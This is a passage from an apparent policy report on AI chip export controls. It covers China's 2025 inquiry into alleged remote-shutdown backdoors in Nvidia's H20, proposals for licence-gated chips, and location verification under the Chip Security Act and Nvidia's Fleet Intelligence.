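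Models hosted on the rest of the campus would be less secure. G42 is building the campus's first large cluster, Stargate UAE, but OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it. The partners planned to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026. An order like the one Anthropic received in June would apply to any model those companies hosted there, even though the machines are in Abu Dhabi. If American companies own four-fifths of the imported chips, Washington could order most of the country's computing to stop, while G42's fifth kept working.

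The published conditions cover who has the chips and whether China can reach them, but not what the models can do or how developers test them. The reporting could still be useful for AI safety, because a government that knows how many chips a company has, and who rents them, can roughly estimate the maximum size of any model trained on them. But the reports go only to BIS, and the UAE gets no matching information about American data centres. The UAE accepted this loss of sovereignty to get chips, not to verify a shared agreement.

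### Do licences push buyers to other suppliers?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, long argued that export controls drive customers to Huawei. In May 2025 he said Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from 95% to about half in four years, and later that year he said it had fallen to zero. David Sacks made a similar argument about the Gulf while he was the White House's AI adviser, warning that China would supply the chips if the United States refused to.

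The argument that export controls push China to replace foreign chips is partly right. The controls gave Chinese companies an urgent reason to buy domestic chips and adapt their software to them, and that work won't be undone if the controls end. But Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had an obvious commercial interest in making the argument, and Beijing had its own reasons to want domestic chips. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* dates China's national plan for a world-leading chip industry to 2014, eight years before the first broad controls on AI chips. China's government has also discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20, which Washington allowed, and Reuters reported in late 2025 that the government had told state-funded data centres to use only domestic chips. China would probably have pursued substitution without the controls, though perhaps with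 less help from private companies that preferred Nvidia.

The evidence from third countries is much less favourable to Huang. Kessler, the BIS head, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, and that most or all would go to Chinese customers. The UAE alone had just negotiated for up to 500,000 faster American chips a year. G42 gave up its Chinese equipment to get American chips. The pull towards Chinese chips was weak in Malaysia, where a deputy minister announced in May 2025 that the country would deploy Huawei's AI chips on a national scale, and the ministry withdrew the statement within days.

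Sacks's warning was therefore premature, but not foolish. If Huawei's output grows quickly after 2028, buyers who waited months for an American licence may remember the delay, and the five countries in the November rule have a new reason to ask Chinese suppliers for prices. For now, they cannot buy in quantity outside the American licensing system, which also covers foreign-made chips that depend on American technology.

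Designing chips at home does not easily avoid US controls either. Under existing BIS rules, a manufacturer such as TSMC must assume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is a controlled AI chip unless the evidence shows otherwise. The November rule gives designers in countries that need licences fewer ways to overcome that assumption. A Brazilian or Saudi chip company would still need US approval, through its manufacturer.

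Buyers have found it much easier to switch to Chinese models than to Chinese chips, because open weights run on American hardware. Singapore's national programme based a 2025 version of its SEA-LION model on Alibaba's Qwen. G42 and Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi also built the first version of their reasoning model, K2 Think, on Qwen. The university based the next version, in January 2026, on weights it had trained itself, which suggests that a country with enough chips can reduce its dependence on Chinese models. Licences for Gulf chips therefore help American efforts to limit that dependence, while the licence requirement for Singapore may hinder them, because a developer with less computing has more reason to start from someone else's weights. If the controls on China lead Alibaba and Moonshot to release models less often, programmes that build on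 their weights will also wait longer for new versions.

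## China's inquiry into Nvidia's H20 chip and the question of remote shutdown

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor" risks in the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia sold in China to comply with US export rules. American licences already control who can buy a chip, and a backdoor, a hidden way past a system's normal security, could also let the supplier access it after the sale. Nobody has published evidence that Nvidia can shut chips down remotely. If it could, a country that owned its data centres and held its own model weights would be almost as exposed as Anthropic's customers were in June 2026.

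### The summons and Nvidia's denial

The summons came about two weeks after the Trump administration let Nvidia resume H20 sales, which it had blocked in April. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the CAC gave two grounds: American lawmakers had called for location tracking in exported chips, and American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. The CAC told Nvidia to explain itself and submit supporting documents.

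The lawmakers had indeed made such a call in May, when two members of the House introduced the Chip Security Act. The bill would require high-end chips to carry "security mechanisms" that detect smuggling, as Tang (2025) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*. A week before the summons, the White House's AI Action Plan had also told officials to explore location checks.

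The CAC did not name the experts it cited. One of the bill's sponsors, Bill Foster, a physicist by training, had told Reuters in May that much of the technology for tracking was already in Nvidia's chips, and independent experts whom Reuters interviewed agreed. Foster also wanted rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. These remarks may be what the CAC had in mind, but Foster was describing what a law could require. He did not say that Nvidia had installed a shutdown switch, and the technology could be mature without being in any H20.

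Nvidia denied the charge the same day. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He argued that a built-in switch would be a gift to hackers and hostile states. His example was the Clipper chip of 1993, an encryption chip with built-in government access that the US National Security Agency promoted. Researchers soon found serious flaws in it.

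Reber was addressing Washington as well as Beijing, since the bill was before Congress. Schneider and Zhang suggest in *Mourning for GPT-4o Boyfriends + Beijing Hates the H20?* that China's security officials wanted this result, because a public quarrel pressured Nvidia to fight the American proposals.

The CAC published no test results and no example of an H20 doing anything it should not. Nvidia published an assurance, but not its firmware's source code or an outside audit, and whatever it gave the regulator stayed private. Nvidia had the harder task, because a company can hardly prove that a chip with tens of billions of transistors contains nothing hidden, while one working example would have proved the CAC's case. Chinese companies had been running H20s since 2024, so their engineers had time to look, and nobody has produced an example. This is fairly good evidence against a crude kill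 switch, but weaker evidence against a well-hidden one that no one has yet used.

State media then described how a remote shutdown might work but gave no proof that the H20 had one. The *People's Daily* demanded "convincing security proofs" from Nvidia, according to The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to state television, said a maker could build in a shutdown by making the chip switch off under certain physical conditions, altering the firmware that loads first, or hiding a flaw in a software update. The account also complained that the H20 was too weak to train the largest models and used too much electricity, which would be reasons not to buy it even if it were secure.

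On 13 August Reuters reported that American officials had been hiding tracking devices in some shipments of high-end chips to catch smugglers. Schneider and Zhang took this as a sign that China's security services had some grounds for suspicion. The report does show that Washington was willing to track chips secretly. But the trackers cannot turn a GPU off, and because investigators put them into particular shipments, they are weak evidence of what Nvidia builds into its chips.

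### How a supplier keeps influence over a chip it has sold

Reber distinguished a hardwired switch from diagnostics, monitoring and security updates that run with the user's knowledge and consent, and he defended the latter. His denial does not rule out more ordinary kinds of influence, because a supplier that provides those services still has some control over the machine.

Firmware gives a chip's maker the most direct control over it. A modern GPU checks the maker's digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, before it loads important firmware. This protects the owner from attackers who want to install their own version, but it also prevents the owner from writing a replacement, so the owner has to wait for the maker's fixes. The maker could in principle use an update to limit the chip, and an owner who cannot read the code would struggle to find the limit.

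The chip's owner still decides whether to install a firmware update. Engineers at a national data centre can keep their GPUs off the internet, test each new version on a few machines first and retain the old one. Refusing updates for long has much the same effect as losing the maker's support, so signed firmware gives a supplier influence over how well a chip works as it ages, but not the ability to shut it down immediately.

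Drivers work in much the same way, but they change more often and are easier to examine. Since 2022, Nvidia has published the source code for part of its Linux driver. Outsiders can check that part, but not the closed firmware underneath it.

A supplier that ends a software licence normally has to go to court to make the customer stop using the software, but some products have enforcement built in. Nvidia's software for dividing one GPU among several virtual computers, for example, slows down if it cannot find a valid licence. This gives Nvidia little power over a national model, because customers can run the licence server on their own premises and the GPU works without the software. But it does show that licence checks on GPUs are an ordinary commercial feature.

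### Proposals for chips that need a renewable licence

In January 2024 researchers at two American think tanks proposed moving such a check into the chip. Their report for CNAS, *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers), described a security module on each high-end AI chip that would check that the firmware was up to date and, where the rules required one, that the chip had a current operating licence. If either check failed, the module would block the chip. Someone who bought a smuggled chip would be unable to renew its licence, and the chip would become useless.

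*Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a RAND report by Kulp and colleagues, calls its version "offline licensing". The chip's maker or a regulator would issue a licence for a set amount of computing, and the chip would need a new one once it had used that up. It could receive the licence without being online. The researchers wanted safeguards that might let companies export chips that US rules would otherwise restrict. No company is known to have built either scheme into a chip on sale, and Nvidia announced the H20's chip family in 2022, before either report appeared.

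A renewable licence would be a much stronger lever than the remote shutdown that the CAC described. A remote shutdown requires sending the chip a command, which a data centre with no outside connection can block. A chip with a renewable licence would stop working if the issuer did not renew it, so isolation would not help. A country that fell out with the issuer could run its models only until its licences ran out, whereas under present arrangements it would lose its chips gradually as they failed.

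The CNAS researchers argued that their mechanisms would need no secret monitoring or backdoor. This matters because a government that knows about a licence can bargain over its terms or buy something else, though it would be just as dependent after signing. Nvidia's warning about single points of failure is also stronger against licensing than it was against the CAC, because anyone who controlled or broke into the licence-issuing system could stop a great many chips at once. Supporters can reply that Nvidia already guards firmware signing keys whose theft would also be a disaster, but today's chips would keep working if those keys disappeared.

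Chinese officials were right to take the proposals seriously as a guide to what Washington might one day require, but the proposals are very weak evidence about the H20.

### Buses in Oslo and chipmaking machines in Taiwan

A case from another industry shows what better evidence of remote access looks like. In 2025 Ruter, the public transport authority for the Oslo region, tested two electric buses inside a mine, where outside signals could not interfere. One was a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong, and the other was an older bus from the Dutch company VDL. Ruter found that Yutong could reach its bus over the mobile network to update software and run diagnostics, including on the system that controls the battery and power supply. Ruter said the manufacturer could in theory use this access to stop the bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus could not receive software updates over the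 air.

Ruter did not find that Yutong had ever misused the connection. Yutong said it used the data only for maintenance and to improve its vehicles. Ruter kept the buses in service because their systems were simple enough to cut off from the outside, and it announced stricter security requirements for future purchases. The Danish transport company Movia, which also had Yutong buses, pointed out that other connected electric vehicles have the same weakness.

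Ruter, the Oslo transport authority, was worried about access through a maintenance channel, which is closer to Nvidia's updates than to a secret switch. The buses were easier to reach, though, because a bus connects to the manufacturer by itself over a mobile network, while the operator of a GPU cluster chooses what to connect. Ruter also said what it had tested and found, which the CAC has not done for the H20. A GPU is far harder to examine than a bus, but China has many more engineers than Ruter.

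There is less evidence that chipmaking machines can be shut down remotely. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Dutch company ASML had assured officials in the Netherlands that it could remotely disable its most advanced machines in Taiwan if China invaded. TSMC uses these machines to print the finest patterns on its chips. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment, and nobody has publicly demonstrated the capability.

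TSMC probably wants a remote shutdown switch in its chipmaking machines as much as their supplier does. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invader would find its factories inoperable, and a remote shutdown would keep an invader from using captured machines. The machines also need frequent servicing, so they would probably stop working before long even without a switch. GPUs need much less help from their maker, so withdrawing support would threaten a national model more slowly than a chip factory.

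### What Chinese companies bought

Beijing was discouraging Nvidia purchases before anyone made accusations about the H20. In September 2024, ten months before the summons, Chinese regulators issued guidance steering AI companies away from the chip, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by Meyer (2024) in *Nvidia shares fall and its Chinese rivals soar*.

*China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reported that by 12 August 2025 Chinese authorities had sent notices to a range of companies discouraging use of the H20, most strongly for government and national security work. The Financial Times reported that the CAC then told large technology companies to stop new H20 orders until a national security review was finished, and that the state planning agency asked companies not to buy any Nvidia chips. *Nvidia shares drop, China tech surges*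 (Gordon, 2025) reported that in September the CAC told companies to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip for the Chinese market.

Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, had said the company might sell up to $5 billion worth of H20 chips in the quarter after the summons if it got permission. It sold about $50 million worth. Kress blamed geopolitics and growing Chinese competition.

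Beijing then changed course, at least partly, on the H200, a chip from the same family as the H20 and roughly six times as powerful. President Trump said in December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy it, and Washington formally allowed the sales in January. Chinese customs at first refused to let the chip in. Later in January, Beijing approved purchases of more than 400,000 H200s by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to *China gives nod to ByteDance Alibaba and Tencent*, a Reuters report in The Standard. Chinese companies had ordered more than two million.

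The approvals came with conditions so restrictive, one source told Reuters, that customers were not yet placing firm orders. MLex's *China greenlights initial Nvidia H200 orders under 70:30 purchase ratio* (2026) reported that buyers had to combine Nvidia's chips with domestic ones in a fixed proportion. In July 2026 The Information reported that total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips, and that officials wanted companies to use Chinese processors first for running models and keep the H200s for training. The first deliveries arrived in August, but James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reported that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

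According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong by early November, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Measured by total processing performance, the metric used in US export rules, the chips in Hong Kong together had more than four times the computing power of the 35,000 chips that Washington had approved for G42.

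On 17 November Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of this generation to China and had no plans to resume. It had sold $2.4 billion worth in the quarter ending 25 October. She gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The simplest explanation is that Nvidia saw little point in adding to a stock of chips that Beijing would not let in.

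### Was suspicion alone enough?

The evidence for this comes mostly from the autumn of 2025. The CAC cited a security review when it halted H20 orders, and H20 sales almost disappeared without any published finding against the chip. In December 2025 the trade scholar Tu Xinquan told China Daily that concerns about Nvidia's chips were not baseless and that some institutions would also stay cautious about the H200 (Ma, 2025, *Security woes may loom over H200 in China*). But Ma, writing for a state newspaper more than four months after the summons, still called the H20's risks "alleged".

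China had used a security finding to steer buyers away from a foreign supplier before. In 2023 the CAC opened a formal review of the American memory-chip maker Micron and failed it less than two months later, and some operators of critical infrastructure had to stop buying Micron's products. As Geopolitechs noted at the time, the summons to Nvidia was a milder step, and the laws it cited capped fines at 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000. Losing the Chinese market was a far greater threat to Nvidia than the fines.

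But the government had other reasons to act. It had been promoting domestic chips for years. According to the Financial Times account in Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips*, officials stepped up their efforts because they felt insulted by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had said that Washington wanted Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". If the CAC had really believed that Nvidia could switch off its chips, it would also be strange for Beijing to approve hundreds of thousands of faster ones from the same family six months later.

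Beijing's conduct is arguably consistent. A hidden shutdown switch could do more harm to a ministry or an army unit than to an internet company, and the guidance was strictest for government work. Training on H200s while running finished models on Chinese chips would also limit the damage from a shutdown, since an interrupted training run can resume later. But the same rules would suit a government that only wanted to build up its own chip industry, and Reuters' sources attributed the import limits to concern about dependence on American technology in general, without mentioning backdoors.

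The allegations did not deter buyers who could choose for themselves. Chinese companies ordered H200s by the million, and by October 2026 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of a weaker Nvidia card, the RTX Pro 5500. On the unofficial market in mainland China, the price of a server with eight H200s tripled in a year to more than six million yuan. C4ADS (2026), an American research group that investigates illicit trade, found that state-funded Chinese universities and research institutes acquired at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, the months just after the summons. Abroad, G42 and Humain kept seeking American licences for Nvidia chips after hearing the same allegations.

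Government orders changed far more purchases than suspicion alone did. Suspicion gave officials a reason that they could state publicly and drop when companies ran short of computing power. Officials also had a better reason for caution than anything the CAC alleged. Washington had stopped H20 sales for three months starting in April 2025 without affecting chips already in China, so Chinese buyers knew that their supply could be cut off whether or not the H20 contained a remote shutdown switch.

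## Location checks under the Chip Security Act and Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over location tracking that was then only a proposal in the US Congress. Congressional leaders have since agreed to put that proposal, the Chip Security Act, into the annual defence bill. Nvidia has told neoclouds outside the United States that they will have to use its Fleet Intelligence software to check where their GPUs are. Congress and Nvidia both say they want to stop smuggling. But a government that bought its chips lawfully could come under the same checks, and an American agency or company would then learn where the chips for its national model are.

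### Smuggled chips

BIS licenses a chip for one destination, but Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, said in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the bureau had no reliable way of knowing where chips end up after the first export. Factories outside the United States make most of the chips, so American officers have few chances to intercept a shipment. A chip may also pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each sale gives smugglers an opportunity to divert it.

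*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That is more than the roughly 400,000 H200s that Beijing approved for import in January 2026. Together, the smuggled chips would have about as much computing power as one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of that time.

The estimate is very uncertain. American indictments and news investigations have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which sets a minimum for the total, and researchers at Epoch AI and CNAS have built statistical models of the rest. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told Tavenner that the total depends heavily on how much smuggling goes undetected. If half does, the true total is twice what investigators have found, and if nine-tenths does, it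 is ten times as large.

AI chips have reached Russia as well as China. According to AI Frontiers, Bloomberg found that more than 8,000 of them, worth $300 million, went to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months. C4ADS, which also counted the chips in Chinese universities, mapped shipments through Southeast Asia and the ownership of a $4.6 billion chip importer already under US scrutiny.

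Nvidia's Jensen Huang said on a trip to Taiwan in 2025 that there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. On 3 December 2026 he acknowledged to the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, as Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

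### What a reply time shows

Most proposals favour a ping-based check. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends a short message to a chip and times the round trip. The chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it, so the server can verify which chip answered. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so the chip cannot be further away than the distance light travels in half the round-trip time.

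Suppose a server in Singapore checks a chip that should be in the neighbouring Malaysian state of Johor. The Chinese mainland is more than 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. If the reply arrives in 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 km away and cannot be in mainland China. In practice, a reply from the mainland would take even longer, because signals in optical fibre travel about a third slower than light in empty space and cables rarely run straight.

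A quick reply rules out distant places but doesn't reveal the chip's exact location. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because a congested network or a roundabout cable also causes delay. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, told Transformer that the server can rule out that the chip is further away than it should be.

CSET puts the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Light travels 32 km and back in about a fifth of a millisecond. Every further tenth of a millisecond of unexplained delay adds 15 km to the possible distance, so the servers have to be close to the data centres they check. An error of 20 miles hardly matters for showing that a chip is outside China, but it matters more for telling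 neighbouring countries apart, since Johor Bahru and central Singapore are less than 20 miles from each other. CNAS (2025) recommended the less demanding version, software that would let a chip's owner prove that the chip is not in China.

The equipment would cost little by industry standards. IAPS estimated that a system would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The higher figure is about what it costs to rent 200 of Nvidia's B300 chips for a year. IAPS also estimated that the firmware update might cost less than $1 million. Researchers have already demonstrated a check of this kind on Nvidia's H100, using servers from Google's cloud. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, told Transformer that, according to Nvidia's documentation, its processors already contain the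 necessary key.

### CSET's comparison of methods

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compares ways of locating a chip. It judges each method on verifiability (whether regulators can confirm a result without relying on the owner's word), accuracy (whether the result is precise enough to act on), security (whether it is hard to fake) and repeatability (whether the check can be repeated as often as necessary).

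Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. Inspections by post or by video, inventory software, satellite positioning, and methods that infer a chip's location from the networks it connects to all fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy. Satellite positioning signals also do not get through the walls of a data centre.

CSET did not score a customer's signed declaration as a separate method. By the same criteria, it would do well on repeatability, because signing a form every quarter takes almost no effort, and badly on verifiability, because it relies on the signer's honesty and smugglers' shell companies would sign it too.

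The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks. The gap should grow as countries install more chips, because a server can check thousands of chips in a day while an inspector has to travel. The researchers still want inspectors to follow up suspicious results. They call the total cost of a location system "feasible but non-trivial".

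They are less enthusiastic about the benefits of location checks than many supporters. A location system would give BIS leads to investigate and make smuggling more expensive, but they think nobody can know how much smuggling it would deter. They also write that its shortcomings have had too little attention. It cannot reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres, and a well-funded opponent might deceive it. It also cannot show who is using a chip, so GPUs in Johor rented to a Chinese company would pass every location check. The November rule on remote access covers that case, but BIS would have to enforce it by other means.

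CSET recommends that BIS first let companies choose any method that meets its criteria, then decide after a trial period whether to prescribe one. It also recommends that a single body keep track of where each chip ought to be, even after several resales, and that a third party certified by BIS run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest. Using a third party is sensible because a chip maker that reports a diverted shipment may lose a customer. It does less for a foreign government, since a company certified by BIS is hardly independent of the US government, even if it is independent of Nvidia.

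### The Chip Security Act, May 2025 to December 2026

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on 15 May 2025, and Senator Tom Cotton introduced a companion bill. The act would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location checks on advanced AI chips before their export or transfer abroad. Licence holders would have to promptly tell the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) if they had credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, was with the wrong user or had been tampered with. Commerce could also keep a record of every such chip's location and current user.

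This first version went well beyond location. It directed Commerce to study "workload verification" (checking what a chip is computing) and ways to modify how illegally acquired chips function, and to require any of these mechanisms it found appropriate. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* interprets such modification as slowing a chip down or fitting it with a kill switch. The draft could have given Chinese officials more to object to than anything found in the H20.

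A U.S. House redraft dated 15 July 2025, two weeks before China summoned Nvidia, doubled the deadline to a year and appears to have removed both of those studies. It also added a clause saying that nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing limits how a chip behaves inside or outside set boundaries, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. The redraft didn't require companies to build location checks into the hardware, so they could use software or firmware instead.

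This clause prevents anyone from reading the Act as an instruction to require a kill switch, but it doesn't forbid Commerce to seek one under other powers or stop a chip maker from adding one. It is therefore weaker than the explicit ban on kill switches described in *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an American advocacy group. The clause still helps foreign buyers, because a future Commerce Secretary who wanted a shutdown mechanism would have to find the authority elsewhere and defend it in public.

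The redraft listed the methods that would count. For each method, the table gives CSET's judgement and what the method would require from the country where the chips are.

| Method in the July 2025 redraft | CSET's judgement | What the host country has to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Ping-based check through a trusted landmark server | Meets all four criteria, at the lowest cost per diverted chip found | Regular signed messages from its chips to an outside server |
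| Periodic on-site audits or inventories | Physical inspections meet all four criteria | Visits by auditors |
| Periodic certificates from a company headquartered in the United States that keeps secure control of the chips | Not among the methods it scored | An American company running the machines |
| Any other method that Commerce finds convincing | Other methods CSET reviewed fall short on security | Depends on the method |

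The certificate suits Microsoft or Amazon, which could vouch for their own data centres abroad. A national supercomputing centre or a domestic cloud company could not use it and would have to choose between outside signals and outside auditors. The November rule on chip exports gives American cloud companies a similar advantage.

On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a new version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act* (2026). *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the new version's deadlines with those of the original. Rehman campaigns for a pause in AI development and disclaims any legal training, but the wording of the two versions supports the comparison.

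| Requirement | May 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security mechanisms on exported chips | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Duty to report diversion or tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Study of further mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Adding those mechanisms | Compulsory if Commerce finds them appropriate, within two years of the study | Optional, within two years of the study |

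If the bill became law this December, chips might not need location checks until December 2027, and any further mechanisms might not arrive until the end of 2030. Rehman finds this far too slow and blames industry pressure, which is plausible but a guess. The bill also calls for "periodic" inspections, which sites could prepare for if they knew the dates. Rehman objects that it doesn't say the inspections should be random or at short notice, as some nuclear inspections are.

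The March text also changed what companies would have to report. They would have to tell BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a "destination of concern", after a reasonable time for repairs. The original required companies to report what they had learned, while the March text would also cover chips that stop responding. However, the check has narrowed from where a chip is to whether it has gone to a forbidden destination.

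In June 2026 an amendment in the U.S. House proposed attaching the Act to the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would have Commerce consult experts in firmware, hardware security, privacy and export compliance, and report to Congress within 210 days. By mid-July lawmakers were moving the Act and two other chip measures into the defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would restrict sales of chips to China, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales of the machines that make chips. Beijing denounced the three measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026).

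Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose consent the leaders needed. He gave it on 3 December, his first signal of support for the measures, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). He did so shortly before opening the hearing at which Huang testified. Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator who backs all three measures, said that every chip leaving the country should carry a tag showing where it goes.

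The negotiated bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December. The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti described two of its chip provisions the next day. One caps supplies of certain chips to China and Macau at half the quantity that goes to users in the United States. The other requires Commerce to refuse licences for the most advanced chips to companies in countries of concern, including China, Russia and Iran. RIA's short report did not mention location checks, but the leaders' agreement five days earlier makes it likely that the Chip Security Act is in the text. The bill still needs votes in both chambers and the president's signature. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so whatever is in the final text will probably become law.

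### What the industry said in public and in private

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill from early on. In July 2025 it and other trade groups wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, calling the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asking for a full technical review before any legislation. In March 2026 it called the proposed mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

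Bill Foster, the Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the Act, says otherwise. He told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had told him the company could implement the measures, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He described their reaction in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked about his account.

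Foster wants the bill to pass, so his recollection of an unrecorded conversation is weak evidence by itself. But Nvidia's later conduct supports him. Less than three weeks after the interview, the company announced that it would require some of its customers to use a location tool it already had. The association's word "infeasible" therefore looks wrong, at least for Nvidia's recent chips. "Untested" is harder to dismiss, because willing customers install the tool to manage their own machines, so it has not been tested against smugglers.

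The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law also objects that compulsory mechanisms could introduce new weaknesses into American chips. This objection is stronger against the original bill, which included a study of ways to modify chips, than against a signed reply to a timed message, which need not expose the data on the chip. But any software that thousands of data centres have to run is an attractive target, and a break-in would do more damage if the software had more capabilities.

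### Nvidia's requirement for neoclouds

On 30 November 2026, less than two weeks after the rule on remote access took effect, Nvidia said that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring software. Huang had returned as chief executive about a week earlier, eleven days after resigning, and was about to face senators over how China gets Nvidia's chips. The timing suggests that Nvidia wanted something to show them.

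Fleet Intelligence is free Nvidia software that dates from 2025. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that it shows operators where their GPUs are worldwide, monitors machine health, and uses cryptography to verify that each GPU is genuine and unaltered. According to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026), it uses server data and signal delay to assess whether chips are at authorised sites. When Nvidia first described the software in December 2025, it said operators could also track power use, how busy the GPUs are, memory traffic, overheating and errors. It said the software could read this information but could not change how a GPU works.

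The operator sees all this, and so, presumably, does Nvidia, which runs Fleet Intelligence as a managed service. Nvidia says that customers can also use the tool to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. Nvidia will keep visiting customers' sites to check that shipments are still where they should be. It has published an open-source version of the tool, so customers' engineers can examine that code before they install it, which they cannot do with a GPU's closed firmware.

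More than 100,000 data-centre GPUs already use the software. That is less than a quarter of the estimated number smuggled to China in two years, and smuggled chips are the least likely to be enrolled. The requirement would enrol many more GPUs. Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers, or what happens to a neocloud that refuses. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia also hasn't said whether BIS will receive data outside audits. This last question matters most to foreign governments, because an audit is occasional and covers one company, whereas a continuous feed would show BIS where enrolled chips are at any time.

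Older chips may be a problem for Fleet Intelligence. It relies on signed reports that Nvidia says work only on its two most recent generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The earlier demonstration showed that an H100 can also prove its identity, so the limit seems to come from the product rather than the chip, and Nvidia could probably remove it. Until it does, a neocloud that runs H100s can give an auditor less evidence than one with newer chips.

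Some sellers welcome the requirement, with reservations. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his firm would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval for GPUs. He worried that the new American rules as a whole could end up "vilifying an entire region", since honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced more compliance requirements. Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* that cloud companies in the region already had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners.

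### What the checks would show about a national model

The two measures would affect different national models. Nvidia's requirement applies to companies that rent out GPUs, so it would affect a model whose developers rent from a local neocloud but not Apertus, which Swiss institutions trained on a public supercomputer. The Act would apply to advanced chips sent to any foreign country, so it would cover the next supercomputer in Switzerland or Finland. It would mostly not cover chips already in place until somebody resold or moved them.

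Under either measure, the United States could learn roughly where a national model's chips are and how many there are. As with the Gulf companies' reports to BIS, the number of chips limits how much training is possible. A site with 1,000 H100s can supply at most 8.8 million GPU hours in a year, about three times what DeepSeek reported for the final training run of DeepSeek-V3. An observer could therefore rule out that the site had trained a model needing ten times as many GPU hours as that run within the year, but could not tell whether the chips trained a language model, forecast the weather or stood idle. The observer would also learn nothing about the weights, the training data or what users asked.

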